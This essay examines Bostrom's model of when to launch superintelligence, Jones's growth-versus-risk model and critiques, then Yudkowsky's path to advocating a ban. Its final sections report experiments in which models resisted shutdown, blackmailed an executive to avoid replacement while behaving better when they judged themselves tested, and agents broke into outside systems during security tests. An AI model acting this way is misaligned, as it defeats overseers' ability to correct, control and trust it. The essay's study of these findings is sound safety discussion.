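In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, from an impersonal view, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Suppose, for example, that a civilisation that survives this century will last a billion years, and that each year is equally good. Delaying superintelligence by a year loses at most one year's worth of value. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds, on average, a hundredth of the billion years, so it would justify a delay of up to ten million years. If the future were only a million years long, the same reduction would still justify a delay of up to ten thousand years.

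Bostrom put this even more strongly in 2013, writing that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. *Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes this claim. Someone who agrees with it should be willing to wait a long time for safer AI, but people could meanwhile destroy themselves by other means. If these have one chance in a thousand of ending civilisation each year, it would almost certainly not survive a delay of ten thousand years. The argument therefore supports waiting only while the risk from AI falls faster than the other risks add up.

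### People who are already alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about which launch date would be best for people alive today. Its simplest model compares only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded down. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

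Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So launching superintelligence increases the average person's remaining life expectancy at any risk below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 more years gives an average of 140 years, compared with 40 without the launch. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent.

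Hunt and Yampolskiy had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering dangerous surgery, who may die during the operation but will die soon without it. This comparison fits a sick eighty-year-old well, but a healthy child less well. It also leaves out that a patient's relatives go on living if the surgery fails, whereas superintelligence could kill everyone.

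Bostrom's 97 per cent figure only compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He doesn't claim that the risk is that high, or that anyone should launch a system that dangerous. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He left the impersonal view for later work and set aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He does claim that existing people would probably live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions about its danger. He calls this "clear" in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his own website, but only "plausible" in the copy on an online forum. "Plausible" seems the better word, because the result depends on several numbers that nobody knows.

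### When waiting pays

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, a later launch may be better than either of those choices. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose research reduces *p* by a fraction *g* each year. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), or about 0.105 for a reduction of 10 per cent a year.

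Launching now gives a person (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ more years on average. Waiting for a short time d*t* changes this in three ways:

- The person gains d*t* years of ordinary life.
- The launch becomes safer, which adds *rp* d*t*/*m*₁ years.
- The person may die before the launch, which costs *m*₀(1 − *p*) d*t*/*m*₁ years.

Waiting pays as long as the two gains are larger than the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and dividing by d*t* gives

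*m*₁ + *rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*), which means *p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom derives the same condition by writing a person's total life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If research does not reduce the risk, *r* is 0 and the limit is again 97 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

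| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(These waits agree with the published ones except for the 31 years. There *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years, the same as for a risk of 80 per cent, which looks like a copying error.)

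Long waits are best when progress on safety is slow but still useful. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if there is hardly any, people die waiting for little added safety. The table also shows that this way of counting can allow a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

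### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so 580 million would die during a wait of 9.4 years. But the wait would reduce the chance of extinction from 50 to 19 per cent, which would save about 2.5 billion of the world's eight billion people on average. Waiting would therefore save far more people than going ahead immediately, even if superintelligence could prevent all 580 million deaths. It probably couldn't, because doctors would need time to get new treatments to everyone.

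About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. As a rough rule, another year of delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 of a percentage point. When the risk is 19 per cent and falling by a tenth of its value each year, one more year would lower it by nearly two points. People should keep waiting under this rule, but in Bostrom's model they launch superintelligence at that point.

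The reason is that his model gives everyone the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades, so far fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 per cent, the formula puts the best time to launch at the point when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, which takes about twenty years if the risk starts at 50 per cent. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But a large part of the apparent urgency comes from overstating how likely young people are to die soon.

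### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom adds several complications to the model. The table uses values from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show how they change how long it is best to wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | launch now |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
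| Future years discounted at 5% | 12.5 years | 55.7 years |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | 6.7 years | launch now |
| 3% discount, later life ten times as good | 4.1 years | launch now |
| 3% discount, twice as good, some risk aversion | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

With a discount rate of 3 per cent, people value a year of life about 3 per cent less for each year they must wait for it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 years at today's values, while 40 years is worth 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately rather than never from 97 to 44 per cent. The discount reflects only a pure preference for having things sooner, because Bostrom counts the chance of dying first separately. Many philosophers think such a preference is irrational, but anyone who has it should value the long life after a successful launch much less.

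A better life after a successful launch would justify taking more risk to launch early, but only up to a point, as long as waiting makes the launch safer. If that life were infinitely good, a person should care only about reaching it, and would compare the risk of dying before the launch with the risk of the launch failing. With the 3 per cent discount and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, it would still be worth waiting until the risk of failure had fallen to about 34 per cent.

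Risk aversion, however, reduces the risk that people would accept. Most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them, even though their average lifespan would be the same. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *L* years of life is proportional to *L* raised to a power. He takes 0.74 as a typical power from studies of how people value their health. At that power, a person would accept the gamble once the chance of winning reached 60 per cent.

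That seems like a very high tolerance for risk. Suppose instead that a person would stake her life on a chance to double it only if that chance were at least 90 per cent. By the same formula, her power would be about 0.15, and she would prefer an immediate launch to none only if the risk were below 42 per cent, even without discounting. The studies Bostrom relies on may describe choices between medical treatments reasonably well, but it's uncertain how well they apply to a bet on 1,400 years.

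### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far safety has improved at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers build AGI, because researchers could then study the actual system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems. In that situation, he advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause before deploying it fully.

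In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years, and 2 per cent after that. If a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, given the discounting, better life and risk aversion in the last row of the table. The risk would be about 39 per cent when AGI arrives, 27 per cent after the first 0.3 years of the pause, and 20 per cent at launch.

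If developers could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and launch it after the same pause of 1.3 years. This would bring the launch forward by five years but raise the risk from 20 to about 26 per cent. The earlier launch is worth the added risk in the model because the five years before AGI would improve safety much less than the first year after it.

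The advice depends heavily on this burst of progress, and the rates of 70 and 25 per cent are Bostrom's assumptions. Researchers might do nearly as well by studying the models they already have, which would leave less reason to hurry. A system capable enough to help with alignment research might also be capable enough to deceive the researchers. The plan also fails if developers hurry to AGI and then cannot stop. Bostrom thinks a leading company could pause until its rivals catch up, but he puts its lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years the scenario requires. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire.

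In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They think its risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. They test it each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk usually passes.

Under these rules, passing a single test at the start would lower the average estimate of the system's risk from 50 to about 20 per cent, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80 per cent. The best plan is to launch early after good results and late after bad ones. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3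 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because the losses from waiting longer would outweigh the gains.

Tests are this useful only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well in them, each pass would make the developers more confident. Bostrom also points out that tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

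### The old, the sick and the young

People of different ages have reason to want different launch dates. If we use life expectancy in the formula and assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, an 80-year-old woman with eight years left should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 54 per cent. At 50 per cent she would launch immediately, because she would probably die during a ten-year wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. She loses almost nothing by waiting for the next few years, so if she only wants to live as long as possible, nearly any improvement in safety is worth waiting for.

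Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that the worst-off should get extra weight, favours launching superintelligence earlier. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them would not live to see a later launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom reports that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their youth is not a reason to wait longer.

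However, if the launch fails, small children will be among the worst-off people, because they will have had only a few years of life. Someone who judges a policy by how people's lives actually turn out should give those children great weight. So prioritarians disagree about the launch date depending on whether they give priority to people with poor prospects now or to people whose whole lives would turn out worst.

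Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy, so living much longer adds little. This view would favour launching superintelligence much later, because failure would deprive the young of a full life, while success would add little for the old. He rejects it because people who are tired of life at eighty are often tired of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they have as strong a claim to another fifty years as a child has to her first fifty.

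### Jones's choice between growth and extinction

"The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In Jones's model, AI makes people richer every year they use it, but each year carries the same risk of extinction, whereas Bostrom treats the launch as a single gamble that gets safer while people wait. Someone planning for society as a whole has to decide how long to keep using AI. According to Bostrom's summary, that decision depends strongly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

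Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. One more year of AI gives them 10 per cent more consumption from then on. The risk of death is equivalent to losing 1 per cent of six times their consumption, or 6 per cent, so they should continue. But as people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then offsets the whole gain.

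How long people should use AI depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as their consumption rises. If a 1 per cent rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 1 per cent less to them, they should use AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of 33 per cent. If it makes an extra dollar worth 2 per cent less, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

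Bostrom also reports that Jones's planner would accept much more risk if AI could lower death rates. Additional years of life lose their value much more slowly than additional consumption does. A cautious person might therefore accept a large risk of extinction for a cure for ageing but not for economic growth. In both models, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

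### What if future people count?

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom left out future generations. He found this very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work had helped persuade people to care about the far future. Häggström expects Bostrom to reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish that calculation first. In a note on the forum, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but the text was already very long. He said the other analysis "might never get done".

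The formula can give a rough answer for the impersonal view, on which the main reason not to wait is the chance that something else will destroy civilisation first. Suppose this chance is 0.1 per cent a year and superintelligence would remove it completely, so *m*₀ is 0.001 and *m*₁ is 0. If the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk is just under 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that means waiting about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years on the original calculation. At today's rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during the longer wait.

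People can want a longer wait without fully accepting the impersonal view. In Bostrom's original model, launching after 9.4 years gives people now alive about 910 more years on average. Launching after 20 years reduces that average to about 813 but lowers the chance of extinction at launch from 19 to 6 per cent. A generation willing to give up 11 per cent of its expected years could therefore reduce the danger to its descendants by about two-thirds.

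A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on extremely small chances of immortality. This isn't quite right, because the reasoning requires a success rate of at least 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent. A medieval king therefore had no reason to risk the world on an alchemist's elixir. But if someone had offered him a 5 per cent chance of immortality and a 95 per cent chance of ending humanity, the calculation would have favoured accepting, and it would have given no weight to anyone born since.

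Bostrom told critics in the discussion that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately makes sense when ethics is complicated. He also argued that governments already give most of their attention to their present citizens and little to people who might live thousands of years from now. These replies justify doing the calculation, but not treating the result as advice about when to launch. People can easily quote his conclusions about surgery and harbours without mentioning the assumption they depend on.

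### What do existing people actually want?

The calculation also leaves out much of what matters to the people it does count. A reader on the forum pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He also noted that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and suggested that AI might help people understand the world by giving better explanations.

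Bostrom answered the point about the end of the world less well. He said it belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had "lamely" set aside. But if people now alive want humanity to continue, a person-affecting view based on satisfying preferences should count that desire, even if it gives no weight to the interests of future people. Bostrom's model treats eight billion deaths in one day as no worse than the same deaths spread over a century, apart from the years of life lost. Many people would disagree, because people who die today usually leave relatives behind, and others can continue their unfinished work.

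Häggström doubts that people would accept anything like the model's terms. He imagines asking someone what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance of living to 1,000. He thinks she would probably dismiss the question as absurd rather than accept a risk of 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. A supporter of Bostrom's calculation could reply that people are confused about what they want, but Häggström calls this paternalism and objects to a form of it that might kill everyone. He also wants most of the world's people to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

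A quick reaction to a strange question is weak evidence about what people would choose after careful thought. Patients who dislike the idea of a dangerous operation sometimes agree to it once they understand what will happen without it. But the patient makes that decision, and can refuse even if surgery would give her more years on average. Bostrom replied on the forum that he was analysing the options without saying who should choose between them. The distinction is fair as long as nobody uses the analysis to overrule people who refuse the risk.

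Averages can also hide how unequal an outcome is. Bostrom notes that the risk in his first calculation could more generally stand for the share of the population expected to die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the others 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, more than 40, so the launch would pass the test. Someone who didn't know which group she would be in might see this as the same gamble as before. But here the deaths are certain, and most people would call the plan mass murder.

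The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Bostrom remarks that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, plausibly as much as 100 per cent. This assumes that survivors would have lives worth living. If the machine or its owners kept them alive in misery for centuries, failure would be worse than death. If that outcome were as bad as success would be good, each percentage point of its probability should count twice as much as a percentage point of extinction risk. Even a small chance of misery could matter if the misery might be extreme.

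### How much longer would people live?

Superintelligence might also give people far fewer than 1,400 extra years. If it raised their remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because the causes of ageing proved too hard to treat, Bostrom calculates that the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately rather than never would fall from 97 to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if life were also twice as good.

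The effect on waiting is just as large. With a life expectancy of 60 years instead of 1,400, and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about 19 years, twice as long as before. Raising life expectancy to a million years makes much less difference, since the best time to launch would be when the risk is 19.2 per cent rather than 18.6. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing therefore has good reason to change the answer, while someone who finds 1,400 years absurdly low has almost none.

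David Wood, who had objected to More's arithmetic on AI risk, proposes treating ageing without superintelligence. If this worked, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence, and it would have less to add. Suppose that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, gave people another 200 years of life on average. If the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth of its level each year, they should then wait 24 years, until it was about 4 per cent.

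Bostrom accepts that slower ageing could justify a longer wait for AGI. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. The wait would lead to fewer extra deaths than a ten-year wait at today's death rates. In his scenario with AGI five years away, if ageing ended as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the risk today were 50 per cent. At a risk of 95 per cent, it would lengthen from 5 to 13.6 years, or to 29.4 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

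He doesn't expect AI short of AGI to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a breakthrough against ageing is more likely to come before AGI if AGI is several decades away. This is reasonable, but the same obstacles would also delay treatments invented by a superintelligence, and in his model death rates can fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched. He also doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough would be if governments spent much more on ageing research, so his results don't show whether that spending would save more lives than reaching AGI a few years sooner.

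## Why do some transhumanists want superintelligence stopped?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that research can lower the risk from superintelligence while people wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the risk is close to 100 per cent with anything like present methods, and that a few more years of research would hardly change it. He doesn't object to the very long lives and enhanced minds that other transhumanists want. As a teenager he wanted them so much that he planned to build a superintelligence himself, but he later gave up one premise of that plan.

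### "As fast as possible"

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his online essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians' list. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he wrote that beings smarter than humans would be incomprehensible and that discussing life after the singularity was futile. The essay also gave an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

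He was confident because he thought intelligence led to goodness. In a later memoir, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that his parents told him experience mattered more than intelligence, and that he concluded anyone who said so didn't understand intelligence. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the question showed the same misunderstanding. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to follow that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality".

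In 1997 he tried to turn this into a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of building a superintelligence is

*p* × *V*(build) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The expected value of not building a superintelligence has the same form. The second term, which covers the case where life is meaningless, is zero in both, so people can choose as if life were certainly meaningful. They have failed for 2,500 years to discover that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to find it. If it then wiped out humanity, that must have been the right thing to do.

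Yudkowsky now finds many faults in this argument. One is that he treated *V*(build) as the value of a world run by a machine that has discovered the truth about morality and obeys it, in effect setting the probability *q* of that outcome to 1. *V*(build) should instead be *q* times the value of success plus (1 − *q*) times the value of failure, and failure might be a catastrophe.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky was less hopeful about his own survival but no less keen on the singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he was still sure that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, but he thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes were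 anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a similar risk is acceptable, but only because existing people might live so much longer, whereas Yudkowsky was then willing to lose all of them.

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed that programmers build a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. It would be less intelligent than people at first but able to redesign itself. He set these dates because he expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity unless someone built a superintelligence first. He also told supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, to evade it if it passed, and to keep in mind that the project might have to move to Australia or China. People who oppose the ban he now proposes make two of the same arguments, that a worse danger makes haste necessary and that governments will get in the way.

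### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build the seed AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated benevolence as something designers had to put into a machine, conceding that it might not appear by itself. But he kept going until late 2002, when, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he understood what his 1997 proposals would have done and knew he "had to stop."

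He had assumed that a moral truth would compel any mind that understood it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says his mistake was to treat "right" and "universally compelling" as the same thing. He had imagined that even an empty mind would notice that it knew nothing about morality and see that it ought to think about it. But in *Could Anything Be Right?*, he points out that a machine can think only by running some particular computation, so an empty mind has no way to begin. A machine that does think has been given a way of judging its conclusions, which may not resemble a human conscience.

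He also came to believe that the project could fail. As a young man he had always worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had thought the future itself was indestructible. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a mistake without ever quite believing that one could happen. He later rejected the excuse that a plan was the best anyone could do at the time, because a good argument for stepping where there might be a landmine doesn't make the step safer.

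None of this made him want a ban yet. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a goal for a safe superintelligence, which was roughly to do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. His institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to work out how to build a superintelligence safely before anyone built a dangerous one. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, called this strategy risky in a comment on the 2008 essay. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

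Legg seems to have been right about the race, since the leading companies didn't wait for a solution. His prediction also helps explain why Yudkowsky came to favor stopping the race, which is the remaining option if a careful project can't win and a careless winner would kill everyone.

### The premise he kept

In January 2002, less than a year before he stopped, Yudkowsky asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. He thought a posthuman life need not be dull, and he still does. In 2008 he wrote that when he thought about the unfairness of human life, death and old age came to mind first. In the January 2026 debate, he told three transhumanists that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences" (Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording).

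The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who is now a fierce critic of the movement, thinks this should worry people. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres accuses Yudkowsky of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety. But Yudkowsky has published that agenda for thirty years, so it isn't hidden. Torres's criticism of Yudkowsky's record is stronger. In 1996 Yudkowsky dated the singularity to 2021, then moved it to 2025, and he also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. That is a fair reason not to hold the old arguments against him, but he can't expect people to rely on his confidence when he has been so sure of one conclusion and then of nearly the opposite.

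### Bostrom's bangs and crunches

Nick Bostrom gave transhumanists a more general reason to fear the technologies they hoped for. His *Existential Risks* appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. His definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and he sorted the possible disasters into four groups:

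- In a "bang", a sudden catastrophe kills everyone.
- In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman.
- In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", posthumans flourish at first, then gradually lose the things people value.

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among his "bangs", sudden disasters that cause extinction. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that defences would be ready before the weapons spread.

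Someone who wanted people to remain as they are would not count a crunch as a disaster. Bostrom's definition gives transhumanists a reason for caution without asking them to give up their hopes, but it also makes a permanent ban look dangerous, because banning superintelligence for ever would cause a crunch if people could become posthuman only with its help. A transhumanist who supports a ban needs either a way to end it or another route to the same future. Yudkowsky favours enhancing human intelligence.

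### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, ask governments to agree on a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it gains resources and avoids being shut down.
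3. Present training doesn't let developers choose a machine's goals or inspect them reliably.
4. Once a superintelligence with the wrong goals escapes control, people won't get a second try.
5. So nobody should build one with present methods.

In an earlier paper from the same institute, Muehlhauser and Helm concluded only that a machine too powerful to stop, with goals unlike ours, "could be disastrous". The book's title is a much stronger claim and requires much stronger premises. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the first four claims, given the ones before it, should be about 41 per cent sure that all four hold (0.8⁴). To be 95 per cent sure of all four, she would need nearly 99 per cent confidence in each. But few people would build a machine with even a 41 per cent chance of killing everyone, so a ban can be justified even if the title's claim is quite doubtful.

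### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Philosophers call the first claim the orthogonality thesis. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, agrees that AIs are "not 'automatically nice'". The best reply comes from people who believe in objective moral truths. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum writer argues that a mind good at general reasoning would also reason well about morality and realise that suffering is bad, much as people worked out ethics with brains that evolved for reproduction.

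This is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1996. It might be true, but the machine would have to care about what it discovered. Con artists often understand their victims' feelings very well without caring about them. People who reason their way to better morals usually begin with some sympathy for others, and a machine might not.

Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking minds at random, and the models seem to absorb human ideas of good and bad as connected wholes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class. Bad conduct in one area can evidently spread to others, which is alarming,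 but good conduct may spread in the same way. That would make friendly goals much easier to reach than if goals were chosen at random from all possible ones.

### Would it seek power?

A machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and more money or computing power would help with most tasks. Critics answer that this argument assumes a machine with a single goal. On its page, the Human+ AI Project objects that Yudkowsky's metaphors assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. In the January debate, Max More asked why an AI wouldn't make trade-offs or "satisfice" (stop when a result is good enough). Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would behave much like an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars.

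A machine that really stopped at "good enough" would have less reason to take over. But companies sell AI agents that persist with long tasks and find ways round obstacles, so they have a commercial reason to train them not to stop there.

Experiments in 2025 gave this claim some support. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when they had told it to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then found that the resistance vanished when the instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths. So the model was probably trying to complete its assignment, with no separate drive to survive. This still fits Yudkowsky's argument, which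 only requires a system to treat its own shutdown as an obstacle to something else.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would be scored. They did real damage for that trivial purpose. These incidents are better evidence than the laboratory experiments because nobody had designed the situation to provoke this behaviour. They still fall well short of showing that a system would try to take over the world, which would require pursuing an aim far beyond the test for a long time.

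### Can developers choose an AI's goals, or see them?

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. They don't write its goals directly, so they hope that training has produced the goals they intended. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected people for having children but still produced people who use contraceptives.

Yudkowsky argued about the same problem long before language models existed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training an AI to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it for producing more. Yudkowsky worried that it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a very capable system would not be fooled by such things. Hibbard was right that machines would learn to tell a happy person from a picture of one,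 and current models understand ordinary human wishes remarkably well. This makes the old fear that AI would take instructions too literally less plausible. But understanding a wish doesn't make a system adopt it, so the fear that AI will understand what people want and not care remains.

Developers can also now inspect models to some extent, so an AI's goals are not completely hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. However, the teams knew that something might be wrong, and the model was no smarter than they were. Yudkowsky compares such research to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, when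 the alien is smarter than you and still improving.

A further weakness of testing is that a model may behave differently when it notices the test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive meant to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In another, the researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. A developer who saw only the second group would think the model much safer than it was. Anthropic had no evidence of such blackmail outside experiments.

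### Would there be a second try?

The main reply to the fourth claim is More's hope that AI will fail in small ways first. Robin Hanson adds that improvements usually spread among many developers, so no single system is likely to get far ahead. In the debate, More asked why several AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against people.

So far the evidence supports their view. Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled and is very fast, but it hasn't put the company out of its rivals' reach, and the break-ins of 2026 were limited failures that people can learn from. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Its investigation was less reassuring. By its own account, the company didn't realise that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack had ended, and a more capable system could do much more in that time.

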